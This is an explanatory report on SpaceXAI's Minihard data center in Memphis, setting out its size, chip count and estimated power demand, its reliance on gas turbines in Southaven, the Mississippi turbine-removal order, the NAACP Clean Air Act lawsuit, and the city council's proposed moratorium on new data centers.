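# The fourth SpaceXAI data center in Memphis and the moratorium proposal it prompted

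## SpaceXAI's Memphis sites before the fourth data center

Minihard is SpaceXAI's four-story data center at 5414 Tulane Road in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence business, already owned the land and ran three other data centers in the area. Musk mentioned the building on his social network, X, in late July 2026, and Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, reported it for the Daily Memphian, a local news site, on July 30. According to council member JB Smiley Jr., the city council found out the same way the public did. Wittenberg (2026), in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*, reported that Smiley learned of the project through social media and responded by proposing a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on permits and site plans for new data centers. The council took the first of three required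 votes on it on August 18.

### What an AI data center is

An AI data center houses specialized processors and the networking, storage, power and cooling equipment that lets them work as one machine. Developers use it to train AI models (build them from very large amounts of data) and then run them for users. The processors in Memphis are GPUs (graphics processing units) from Nvidia.

The industry measures a data center's size in chips, which do the calculating, and in megawatts (MW), because electricity limits how many chips a building can run. Floor area is a poor guide, since two buildings with the same footprint can hold very different amounts of equipment.

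The first clusters at SpaceXAI's two oldest Memphis sites have similar numbers of chips but different computing capacities. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock offering, lists about 100,000 H100 chips for the first cluster at the oldest site and about 110,000 newer GB200 chips for the first cluster at the second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents". By that measure, the newer cluster has nearly three times the computing capacity, with 278,000 H100-equivalents compared with 100,000.

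Megawatt figures vary with what they include. IT power covers the computing equipment but not cooling or other overhead. SpaceX reports 210 MW of "compute power" for the GB200 cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean only the servers that hold the GPUs, and puts the IT power at 239 MW. The whole building draws more than either figure.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023. Its main product is the chatbot Grok. xAI acquired X in 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms.

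Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June. On July 6, about three weeks before Minihard came to light, xAI announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Some journalists still wrote "xAI" in August. On October 4, Musk posted that he would rename the unit SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but he gave no timeline, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Sources from October 2026 on may therefore call the company SpaceXSI.

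The company rented its first Memphis data center for almost two years. In May 2026, CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026) reported from public records that a SpaceX affiliate had bought the property, with 785,000 square feet of building space on 217 acres, for $185 million. The seller was Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that buys and renovates industrial buildings. The price was small compared with the cost of the equipment inside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the data center's capital cost at $12.9 billion.

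Affiliates also hold land elsewhere in the area. The company has dealt with the city of Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line, through MZX Tech LLC (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). A search of local property records for only "xAI" or "SpaceXAI" could easily miss a purchase.

### Colossus 1

The first data center occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in southwest Memphis. It is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that freedmen founded in 1863, and the gas turbines the company installed at the site without a permit led to protests and a lawsuit (Word In Black, *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom*, 2026).

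Sources differ on when Colossus 1 opened. CoStar News reports that xAI began operating the property as a data center in June 2024. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 24 of that year and the first working chips to August 11, with 100,000 H100s in place by September 2. SpaceX says it brought its first cluster online in 122 days. Counted from Epoch AI's construction date, that period ends on August 24, between its dates for the first working chips and the 100,000 H100s. The company probably moved in during June and began computing in late summer.

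The site then grew quickly, to about 150,000 H100 chips and 50,000 of the related H200 by February 2025. By July the company had added 30,000 of the newer B200. Epoch AI estimates the total at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power. Its power estimate dipped to 268 MW in September and October 2025, while the company removed air-cooled chillers and built cooling towers, and recovered in November.

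SpaceXAI no longer uses this capacity itself. In May 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, signed an agreement for all of it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceXAI's earlier disclosures add up to 230,000 GPUs, a difference that Epoch AI considers minor.

### Macrohard and Macroharder

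Colossus 2 is a campus on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi line. SpaceX uses the name for its "data centers in Memphis, Tennessee and in Southaven, Mississippi" and treats them as a single training cluster. The company trains its own next models there, including Grok-5.

Macrohard, the first building on the campus, is a converted warehouse on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a part of Memphis that borders Mississippi. The name is a play on Microsoft. In the prospectus, "Macrohard" refers to a software project for automating office work, not to the building.

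Satellite images show land clearing beside the warehouse at the end of February 2025. By early September the company had installed 121 chillers, which Epoch AI estimates could cool about 200 MW of equipment. Epoch AI dates the first cluster, the 110,000 GB200s, to October 19. A second cluster followed, with 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 MW of compute power. SpaceX says it brought this cluster online in 64 days. According to Epoch AI, both clusters were running by April 2026, with an estimated 490 MW of IT power. Both were most likely inside Macrohard, because the company had only begun installing cooling equipment for the next building by then.

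That next building appears to be Macroharder, in Southaven. Epoch AI numbers the buildings instead of using Musk's names, so this match is inferred from the order of construction. Musk announced the purchase on X on December 30, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) placed the building next to Colossus 2, citing a report by The Information. On January 8, 2026, Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, presented the project, which the state spelled MACROHARDRR, as the largest in the state's history, with an investment of more than $20 billion.

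The Mississippi Governor's Office press release *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) gives February 2026 as the start of operations, but a large-scale start that month looks doubtful. In its June prospectus, SpaceX still described the next 220,000 GB300 chips at Colossus 2 as a future addition. Epoch AI concluded that these chips had the power and cooling they needed by June 15, but it based this on equipment visible outside the buildings, which cannot show how many chips were running.

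With that expansion, Epoch AI puts the whole campus at 946 MW of IT power and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about four times the computing capacity of Colossus 1. It puts the capital cost at $35.8 billion and lists the users as SpaceXAI, the coding-software maker Cursor, and Anthropic, which began using the campus in June 2026.

Many accounts put the company's Memphis operations at two gigawatts (2,000 MW), but they don't all count the same buildings. Musk said in January that Macroharder would bring the total to about that level, months before anyone outside the company was discussing Minihard. In August, State Representative Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown and supports the moratorium, gave the same total for four data centers, including Minihard, in an op-ed that Word In Black quotes. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 add up to roughly 1,290 MW of IT power in June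 2026, and to 1,870 MW in early 2027, once the company completes another building. Musk and Pearson may have meant total electricity, not just IT power. Even so, two gigawatts seems to describe the finished campus better than what was running when Minihard became news.

### Why Minihard is the fourth, and sometimes the third

Musk called Macroharder "our third massive data center in the greater Memphis area", and by that count Minihard is the fourth. Wittenberg and Word In Black also describe it as the fourth.

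Minihard is the company's fourth data center in the Memphis metropolitan area but its third in the city itself. Hardiman (2025) reported in *XAI buys building for 3rd Memphis-area data center in Southaven* that the company had two data centers in Memphis when it bought the Macroharder building in Southaven, Mississippi.

| What is counted | Buildings included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in greater Memphis | Colossus 1, Macrohard, Macroharder, Minihard | 4 |
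| Data centers inside the city of Memphis | Colossus 1, Macrohard, Minihard | 3 |
| Data centers on the Colossus 2 campus | Macrohard, Macroharder, Minihard | 3 |
| Sites, as Epoch AI counts them | Colossus 1; Colossus 2 as a whole | 2 |

Other counts in the press fit this scheme once it is clear which sites each writer included. The Memphis Flyer wrote in August that the company "operates three data centers in the Memphis area", most likely because Minihard was not yet running. Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven*, mentions three known data centers on the campus, which leaves out Colossus 1 on the other side of town. That article concerns a later Southaven project, and by November Musk had confirmed two new sites at Colossus 2, according to the Daily Memphian's *Musk confirms two additional sites near Macrohard data center*. "Fourth" therefore refers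 to the count in the summer of 2026, not the eventual size of the campus.

Of these numbers, the count inside the city matters most for the moratorium. A Memphis ordinance has no force in Mississippi.

### Who decides what

The Memphis City Council has thirteen members and makes the city's laws. An ordinance needs a majority in each of three votes, called readings. The council also votes on some dealings with the company, such as sales of city land. In 2025, the Memphis Flyer reported, a council committee questioned company representative Brent Mayo about a plan to sell land for a wastewater treatment plant, and one member, Cooper-Sutton, voted against the plan.

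Mayor Paul Young runs the city administration and does not sit on the council. He can try to attract companies and negotiate with them. By the summer of 2025, CoStar News reported that he and business leaders backed the project. The Greater Memphis Chamber, which helped bring the company to the city, is a private business association with no power to approve construction.

The Division of Planning and Development, a joint agency of Memphis and Shelby County, makes routine decisions about buildings. Its staff apply the zoning code, review site plans and handle building permits. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, supplies electricity, gas and water. It has no authority over zoning, but developers must ask it for large supplies of grid power. Epoch AI used an MLGW update on power requests as one of its sources for Colossus 2.

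Zoning largely determines whether a project goes before the council. The zoning code lists the uses allowed in each district. If an owner's plan fits the code, staff check the drawings against the rules and issue permits without a council vote, a process called by-right development. A plan that does not fit needs a rezoning or some other special approval, which normally involves public hearings and elected officials.

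Word In Black notes that Colossus 1 was built in an area already zoned for industry, when Memphis had no real regulations for data centers. Hardiman wrote in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that all of Musk's existing local data centers are in industrial districts, and expected an ordinance not to affect them. Industrial zoning would also explain how a four-story data center could go up on Tulane Road without a council vote, and why Smiley could first hear of it on social media. Hardiman, however, was discussing the moratorium's reach, not Minihard's permits.

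It also explains the form of the proposal. The moratorium would stop the city from issuing building permits or site plans for new data centers, according to the Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (2026). A by-right project still needs those approvals. In Southaven, the mayor and Board of Aldermen make the equivalent decisions, and they voted on the design of SpaceXAI's next building there on September 1.

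## The Minihard building: location, size and computing power

Minihard stands at 5414 Tulane Road, on the Memphis side of the Colossus 2 campus. The company filed a building permit application for it with the Division of Planning and Development in March 2026, months before Musk used the name in public. The application describes a four-story building of about 312,000 square feet, roughly 75 feet high, on a 79-acre parcel, at a cost of about $659 million. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site* cites the trade publication Data Center Dynamics for these figures and credits the Memphis Business Journal with the original report.

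The building is small for its site. If its four floors were equal in size, each would have 78,000 square feet, and the building would cover less than two acres. Macrohard is about a quarter of a mile away, Macroharder is just over half a mile away, across the state line, and Colossus 1 is almost eight miles away.

### The landowner and the permit applicant

According to Teslarati, the permit applicant was xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called. The landowner is probably CTC Properties, an xAI affiliate. CTC bought several parcels in the 5400 block of Tulane Road for almost $80 million in March 2025, according to a news report quoted on Lockwood's website about AI supercomputers. The *xAI* listing for Macrohard on Baxtel, an online data center directory, describes the purchase as three parcels totaling 100 acres, made up of an existing warehouse that became Macrohard and two neighboring plots. Neither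 source mentions 5414 Tulane Road specifically, but the address is in that block and the site adjoins the warehouse.

The reported acreages are harder to reconcile. Baxtel lists the property at one million square feet, which must mean the warehouse, since 100 acres is more than four million square feet. If Minihard's parcel takes up 79 of the 100 acres, only 21 remain, too few for a single-floor warehouse of that size, which would cover about 23. The 79 acres may therefore include Macrohard, or the company may have redrawn the boundaries or bought more land. The deed for 5414 Tulane Road would show which explanation is correct.

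### What the $659 million covers

The permit value is a small part of what a working data center costs. Epoch AI estimates that the capital cost of Colossus 2 rose from $18.6 billion in April 2026 to $35.8 billion in June, when Epoch added 220,000 GB300 chips to its count. Minihard is to hold the same number of chips. If equipping it costs about as much as that increase, the total would be around $17 billion, and the permit value would be about 4% of that.

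Even so, $659 million is a lot for a building of this size. It comes to about $2,100 per square foot, which suggests that the figure includes some of the electrical and cooling systems as well as the structure.

### 220,000 chips in a smaller building

Musk gave the chip count on July 29 in a reply on X to a user who had posted drone footage of the campus. He wrote that Minihard would have 220,000 GB300s, as many as Macroharder, and the same 800-gigabit network cards, but "in an improved, much denser configuration" (quoted in Larkin, 2026, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, Broadband Breakfast).

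A company presentation repeated the number in August. Basenor's *xAI Builds 'Minihard' Data Center in Tennessee, Adds 220K GB300 GPUs* describes a clip from the presentation that shows Minihard as the smaller of two buildings with equal numbers of chips. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, and its article wrongly puts Macroharder in Tennessee, so the clip is better evidence than the article's commentary. But the clip comes from the company, so it does not independently confirm Musk's figure.

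"Denser" here means more chips per square foot of floor. The closest comparison with known figures is Macrohard, a million-square-foot building that most likely holds the campus's first two clusters, which also total about 220,000 chips. That works out to about 4.5 square feet per chip. Minihard would have about 1.4, fitting the same number of chips into less than a third of the space. These figures are averages over the whole building, including corridors and equipment rooms.

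The extra density probably does not come from putting more chips in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. NVIDIA's standard rack for the GB300, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If SpaceXAI uses that rack, Minihard needs about 3,060 of them, or about 760 per floor. Each would have about 100 square feet of building space, including its share of the aisles and other areas. The company could save space by stacking the racks on four floors, placing them closer together and keeping most of the cooling equipment outdoors. Basenor suggests that denser racks or more liquid cooling could explain the density, but the company has not described the layout in detail.

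Because Minihard was purpose-built, SpaceXAI could plan its floors around the racks from the start, whereas at Macrohard it had to fit its equipment into a warehouse designed by someone else. Shorter distances between racks also allow shorter cables between chips, which constantly exchange data during training.

A denser layout concentrates the chips' electrical load, and therefore their heat, in a smaller space without reducing either.

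### How much power the building needs

SpaceX has not published a power figure for Minihard, but its prospectus gives enough information for an estimate. The second cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 MW of compute power, or 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At that rate, 220,000 chips need 440 MW.

Two kilowatts per chip is more than the GB300 itself draws, which Lockwood gives as 1,400 watts at most. The other 600 watts would cover each chip's share of the rest of the server, such as the ordinary processors, memory and networking. A full rack of 72 chips would draw about 144 kW.

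The 440 MW figure covers only the GPU servers. Epoch AI estimates the campus's IT power at about 14% more than the compute power given in the prospectus. The same margin would put Minihard's IT power at about 500 MW, before cooling and other overhead.

Epoch AI's estimates for the whole campus show how it expects the load to grow:

| Date | Chips added | Total compute power, from the prospectus | Total IT power, estimated by Epoch AI |
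|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | more than 830 MW | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | not stated | not stated | 1,531 MW |

The last step is a rise of 585 MW, 145 MW more than the simple estimate of 440 MW for Minihard. About 60 MW of that gap arises because the estimate measures server power and the rise measures IT power. In IT power, the estimate would be about 500 MW.

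The remaining 85 MW or so comes from Epoch AI's projection method. Epoch AI estimated how much power and cooling equipment the whole campus would have by February 2027 and calculated how much computing that could support, rather than starting from Musk's 220,000 chips. Its projected increase in computing capacity, 712,000 H100-equivalents, corresponds to about 280,000 GB300s, or about 60,000 more than Musk announced for Minihard. The projection therefore either includes extra chips elsewhere on the campus or overstates what the company will install.

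The 585 MW figure may be an overstatement. Epoch AI expects the permanent cooling equipment to support only about 1,390 MW by then, and says the campus would need mobile coolers to reach 1.5 gigawatts (GW). The planned cooling alone adds about 540 MW, which is closer to Minihard's 500 MW. Better estimates for the building are 440 MW for the servers and about 500 MW for all the computing equipment.

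### The "next phase" in the prospectus

SpaceX's prospectus appears to include an early description of Minihard. It says the "next phase of expansion" at Colossus 2 will add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW of compute power. Larkin concluded that this probably meant the new building in Memphis. But the numbers fit Macroharder equally well, because Musk gave both buildings the same number of chips.

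The timing suggests that the next phase is Macroharder rather than Minihard. Epoch AI dates that phase to no later than June 15, 2026, when Minihard was still an unfinished shell. By then, Epoch AI had found enough cooling at the site for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both figures are somewhat below its 946 MW estimate for the campus but far above its April estimate of 490 MW.

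SpaceX's later results strengthen the case. The company reports its nameplate compute draw, which is the number of GPUs installed in its data centers multiplied by the power each one needs, excluding cooling and other overhead. The prospectus put this at 1.0 GW on March 31, and in its second-quarter earnings call on August 4, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 GW at the end of June. The 400 MW increase matches the next phase, and a building with half a roof in mid-June could hardly have held the added GPUs two weeks later.

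SpaceX's figure counts the chips inside the buildings, which satellite images don't show, so most or all of the 220,000 were probably in place by the end of June, though not necessarily all running.

Epoch AI's IT power estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 add up to about 830 MW in April and 1,290 MW in June, both lower than SpaceX's figures. SpaceX may use a higher power rating for each chip, or it may have installed some chips earlier than Epoch AI thought. The increases are close, at 456 MW for Epoch AI and 400 MW for SpaceX, and neither is large enough to cover both Macroharder and another 440 MW at Minihard. The prospectus passage therefore describes Macroharder, and Minihard's chips are additional.

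### Whether Epoch AI's "Building 3" is Minihard

Epoch AI lists a Building 3 that is almost certainly Minihard. Half its roof was in place on June 15, 2026, and Epoch AI expects the company to complete the building in February 2027.

The best evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers for paying clients. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) says that the firm told its clients on June 23 about a new building under construction at Colossus 2, and that the building is now publicly known as Minihard. Epoch AI's entry on the half-finished roof is dated eight days earlier.

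The company's later projects in Southaven could not have had half a roof in June. When SemiAnalysis identified further sites at Colossus 2 on September 14, no data hall had started to go up there, and Southaven officials voted on the design of the next building only that month. Macrohard and Macroharder are Buildings 1 and 2 in Epoch AI's numbering, which leaves Minihard as the only candidate.

### How far construction had come

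Within two weeks of Musk's post, published sources variously had the building planned, under construction and built:

- On July 29, Musk wrote that Minihard "will have" its chips. Larkin describes the drone footage he was answering as showing a facility under construction, but the same article says that the company was "preparing to construct" it.
- On July 30, Hardiman's headline said that SpaceXAI "has built" the data center.
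- In August, Data Center Map's *5414 Tulane Road*, an entry in another online directory, still listed the site as planned.
- On August 12, Epoch AI updated its page and kept February 2027 as the completion date.

The building was past the "planned" stage, since it had half a roof in June, but calling it "built" was probably premature unless that meant only that the outer structure was up. A data center can look finished from outside months before it has the power, cooling and chips to run.

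Epoch AI's date is a forecast based on evidence that was already several weeks old, as the latest satellite image on its page is from June 23. The page's February 2027 entry also covers power and cooling for the whole campus, so it may describe a later stage than the building's completion.

SpaceX seemed to be working to a faster schedule. In the August earnings call, SpaceX said it expected to end 2026 with over 2 GW of compute capacity, at least 600 MW more than at the end of June. Minihard's 440 MW would supply most of that increase. Without Minihard, the company would have needed another large site within five months. According to the prospectus, SpaceX brought the first Colossus 2 cluster online in 91 days, which suggests that equipping a building need not take long.

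There were also signs that the expansion might slow. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reported that Musk had replaced several leaders of the data center team with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses after "some civil engineering concerns". In September, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported that the new team was departing from Musk's usual "move fast" style. It is unclear whether either change affected Minihard.

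The building appears to have been finished or nearly finished by November. On November 3, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote of Minihard "finishing construction in just ~5 months". They gave no starting date, and their wording could describe either a finished building or one on schedule. But work must have started well before mid-June, when the roof was half complete, so a five-month build would have ended by about October. Epoch AI had forecast a date several months later, but SemiAnalysis had much newer information.

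It is less certain whether the chips are running. Of these sources, only the directory Baxtel says that the data center is operating. In late November, it listed Minihard as "fully operational", but it gave no evidence, and the description on the same page still called the building a "planned" investment. The evidence shows at most that SpaceXAI had completed, or nearly completed, the building by early November 2026. SpaceXAI may have started installing or running chips by then, but Baxtel's label is not enough to establish that.

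## How Minihard depends on the rest of the campus

Minihard will most likely run on electricity from a gas plant about a mile south, in Mississippi. SpaceXAI built the plant to power the whole campus, so any trouble there also threatens the new building.

Little is on record about Minihard's own connections beyond its address and its network cards. Most details of its power, cooling and water are inferred from its neighbors.

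### Network links and customers

xAI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), a page of company statements, describes the campus as "the world's largest integrated supercomputer". That implies that chips in different buildings can work on one training job, which takes very fast connections between them. Minihard is close enough to Macrohard and Macroharder for such links to be practical, and its network cards, the same type as Macroharder's, would make it easier to combine the two buildings' chips. But the cards only connect each server to a network. SpaceXAI could also run Minihard as a separate cluster.

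SpaceXAI has not said who will use Minihard. Its main outside customer on the campus is Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. About 220,000 of those are at Colossus 1 and roughly 105,000 are at Colossus 2. Macrohard and Macroharder together have about four times the latter number, so Anthropic's contract does not depend on Minihard. But Minihard could replace capacity that SpaceXAI has rented out.

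### The gas plant in Southaven

The power plant is at 2875 Stanton Road in Southaven, on a site that SpaceXAI's affiliate MZX Tech bought from Duke Energy. The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025) reported that the city's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, expected the plant to power the company's data center at 5420 Tulane Road, about a mile north. That data center, Macrohard, is next door to Minihard. According to Scientific American, the plant burns gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee. The company generates its own power because the grid could not deliver enough on the company's schedule.

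Utility records support this account. In a public update in May, MLGW (2025) described the gas supply at Tulane Road as a small domestic line, far too little to fuel a large power plant. The company had asked for more gas, and MLGW was studying the request. Since Macrohard already receives power from Southaven, the company would need to extend the connection by only about a quarter of a mile to reach Minihard. That extension is likely, but no public document confirms it.

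The plant began with temporary gas turbines mounted on trailers. The company had 27 of them in January 2026 and 69 by mid-July. Their combined nameplate capacity, the manufacturers' rated output, was about 1,775 MW, which Scientific American compares with the largest power plants in Mississippi. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) also lists the output expected from each turbine under local conditions, and those figures add up to 1,702 MW.

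A permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines will replace them on the same site. Mississippi's permit board approved the plant's air permit in March 2026, and at least 27 of the turbines were under construction in July. Environmental groups are challenging the permit.

### The order to remove 69 turbines

Mississippi's environmental regulator had allowed the temporary turbines to run without air permits. It classed them as "mobile sources" in a July 2025 letter, on the understanding that each would stay on its trailer and leave within 12 months. The first three were due to reach that limit at the start of August 2026.

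On July 30, 2026, the day after Musk's post about Minihard, the state commission completed an agreement with MZX Tech that sets a removal date for every turbine. It also bars the company from bringing more mobile turbines to Stanton Road after July 15. Nine of the 69 turbines arrived in the week before that cutoff.

Most of the turbines keep their 12-month limit, but 13 can run until December 31, 2026. Mississippi Today reported that this extends some deadlines by up to five months. The order attributes the extension to supply problems that had delayed some of the permanent turbines. Because each 12-month period starts when a turbine arrives, the 42 that arrived in March 2026 or later can stay into 2027, the last of them until July 14.

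Environmental groups objected that the agreement would allow "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year, the Memphis Flyer reported. The first 11 turbines were due to stop in August, and SuperTalk Mississippi reported that the company had shut them off by late that month. The next two are due to stop by December 17.

### Whether enough power remains for Minihard

Minihard would raise the campus's IT power needs to about 1,450 MW, adding about 500 MW to the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated for June. The table compares that load with the temporary turbines' expected output, assuming that SpaceXAI keeps each one until its deadline. The last column shows how many permanent turbines, at about 29 MW each, would fill the gap.

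| Date | Temporary turbines left | Expected output | Permanent turbines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW | 0 |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | 1,429 MW | 1 |
| Start of January 2027 | 42 | 1,197 MW | 9 |
| End of March 2027 | 35 | 987 MW | 16 |
| End of April 2027 | 24 | 692 MW | 26 |
| End of May 2027 | 11 | 315 MW | 39 |
| Mid-July 2027 | 0 | 0 MW | 50 (the plant will have 41) |

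These are minimums because they leave out cooling and allow no spare turbines for repairs, so the real margin could be much thinner. In June, when the plant had 60 turbines with an expected output of 1,432 MW, Epoch AI calculated that it could support about 900 MW of IT power. Epoch AI may have counted fewer turbines than the state did, but its estimate suggests that a large share of the output does not reach the computers.

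In late 2026, the company could probably run part of Minihard on the temporary turbines, but not all of it alongside everything else. The hardest period comes in spring 2027, when the company must shut off 31 turbines with a combined output of 882 MW between March 23 and May 8. If all 27 permanent turbines under construction in July 2026 were running by the end of April, they would just cover the computers' needs at that point.

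The finished plant's 1.2 GW would be about 250 MW less than the computers alone would use with Minihard at full load. The company needs another source of power for the complete campus, even if it meets every construction date.

The ban on new mobile turbines applies only to Stanton Road, so SpaceX could try to install some elsewhere. It plans to buy $2.8 billion worth of gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion worth of mobile ones, according to The Decoder's report on the prospectus. The prospectus also describes a gigawatt-scale set of Tesla batteries paired with gas turbines, according to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, an investor's blog post by ekavc. Batteries help less than turbines because something else has to charge them, but they can smooth sudden changes in demand or cover a short outage.

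### What MLGW and the Tennessee Valley Authority provide

The other obvious source of power is the public grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, generates electricity and sells it to local utilities such as MLGW, its largest customer.

TVA's board approved a large grid supply for Colossus 1 in November 2024. LPM (2024) reported that TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, told reporters it had "an obligation to serve" but could set conditions. One condition was that the company must cut its power use when demand is high. By May 2025, Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW and the company had asked for another 150 MW.

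At Tulane Road, by contrast, MLGW said in the same month that the company was using little electricity and had not submitted a final request for more. The two sides had discussed amounts from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. In August 2025, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said that the utility would provide only a small amount and that TVA might not provide much either (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*).

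A year later the company tried again, asking TVA to supply more electricity directly to Colossus 2, according to Hardiman's August 2026 article *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. The request is consistent with the shortfall in the table, though the power could also be meant for the company's later buildings in Southaven. On August 20, TVA's board approved a new rate for data centers, about 10% higher on average than what they were paying, according to Nashville Scene.

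The campus is well placed for a grid connection. MLGW noted a very large substation just west of the Tulane Road site and a TVA gas plant just across the border. But at Colossus 1, the company had to wait for an engineering study, transmission upgrades, a new substation and TVA's approval before it received its first 150 MW. If TVA requires similar steps here, a request made in August 2026 may not produce much power by the spring.

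### From the Colossus 1 turbines to Southaven

The company had used temporary turbines before. Colossus 1 had at least 16 by June 12, 2024, with a capacity of 105 MW, according to a July 28, 2026 letter to Musk from Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2026). The Shelby County Health Department said the turbines did not need permits.

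The number of turbines eventually reached 35. Pallone dates the increase to between June 2025 and March 2026, but those dates must be wrong, probably by a year, because one of the articles he cites for it appeared in April 2025. Scientific American also reports that flights over the site showed 35 turbines before the county issued a permit. The company had applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines permanently, and the county approved them that July.

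An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, said the other turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 at about the time similar ones began to appear in Southaven. A company manager had described the plan for Colossus 2 as copying and pasting from the first site.

### The Clean Air Act suit

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech over the Southaven turbines on April 14, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026), published that evening, confirms the date. Larkin gives the date as February, probably because on February 13 the group's lawyers at Earthjustice sent the company a formal 60-day notice of their intent to sue.

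The suit concerns the first 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP argues that together they form a power plant, which needs an air permit before anyone builds or runs it. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May, when it counted 33 turbines, it also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continued.

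The company relied on the state's "mobile source" exemption. But the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had noted in a rule published in January 2026 that it treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight, for *'A different set of rules'*, that the rule did not change its position, because the turbines were exempt under state law.

The US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side in June and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the suit threatened AI development and the military's use of Grok. The company separately argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and challenged the part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens bring such cases (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026).

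The court turned down the Justice Department on October 19, and on October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown refused the company's request to dismiss the suit. Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's air-quality plan adopts, and that citizen suits are constitutional. She accepted that the regulator had told the company it was exempt, but said the court did not have to follow that view.

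The case can now go forward. Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The site, a small outlet that follows the litigation, also says the company tried to have a federal appeals court pause the case.

The October 30 ruling weakens the legal basis of the removal schedule. In the July order, the state and the company agreed that the turbines had not violated Mississippi's permit rules, because they were mobile sources. Brown has rejected that reading. If the NAACP wins an order to stop the turbines early, Minihard and the rest of the campus could lose power well before the deadlines in the table. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

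### Pallone's figures and the company's reply

Pallone's emission estimates are much higher than those in the original suit, partly because the company had added many turbines by July. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* gives the figures for the first 27 turbines.

| Pollutant | First 27 turbines, tons a year | At least 60 turbines, in Pallone's letter, tons a year |
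|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | more than 1,700 | about 5,000 |
| Carbon monoxide | 500 | more than 7,000 |
| Fine particles or particulate matter | up to 180 | hundreds |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | more than 40 |

Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can worsen asthma. All of these figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit in a year, not measurements of what they did emit. Pallone's figures come from exhibits the NAACP filed in its case, so they don't independently support the suit. Estimated carbon monoxide emissions rise about fourteenfold between the two estimates, while the number of turbines slightly more than doubles. The newer turbines lack some of the controls fitted to many of the older ones, but the two estimates probably also rest on different assumptions.

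Pallone called the company's reading of the Clean Air Act "clearly wrong" and asked Musk for a full list of turbines by August 11. Two days after the letter, the company announced the removal agreement. It said it was investing to equip all its mobile turbines with advanced emission controls, including selective catalytic reduction, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. It also said monitoring showed local air quality meeting or exceeding EPA standards.

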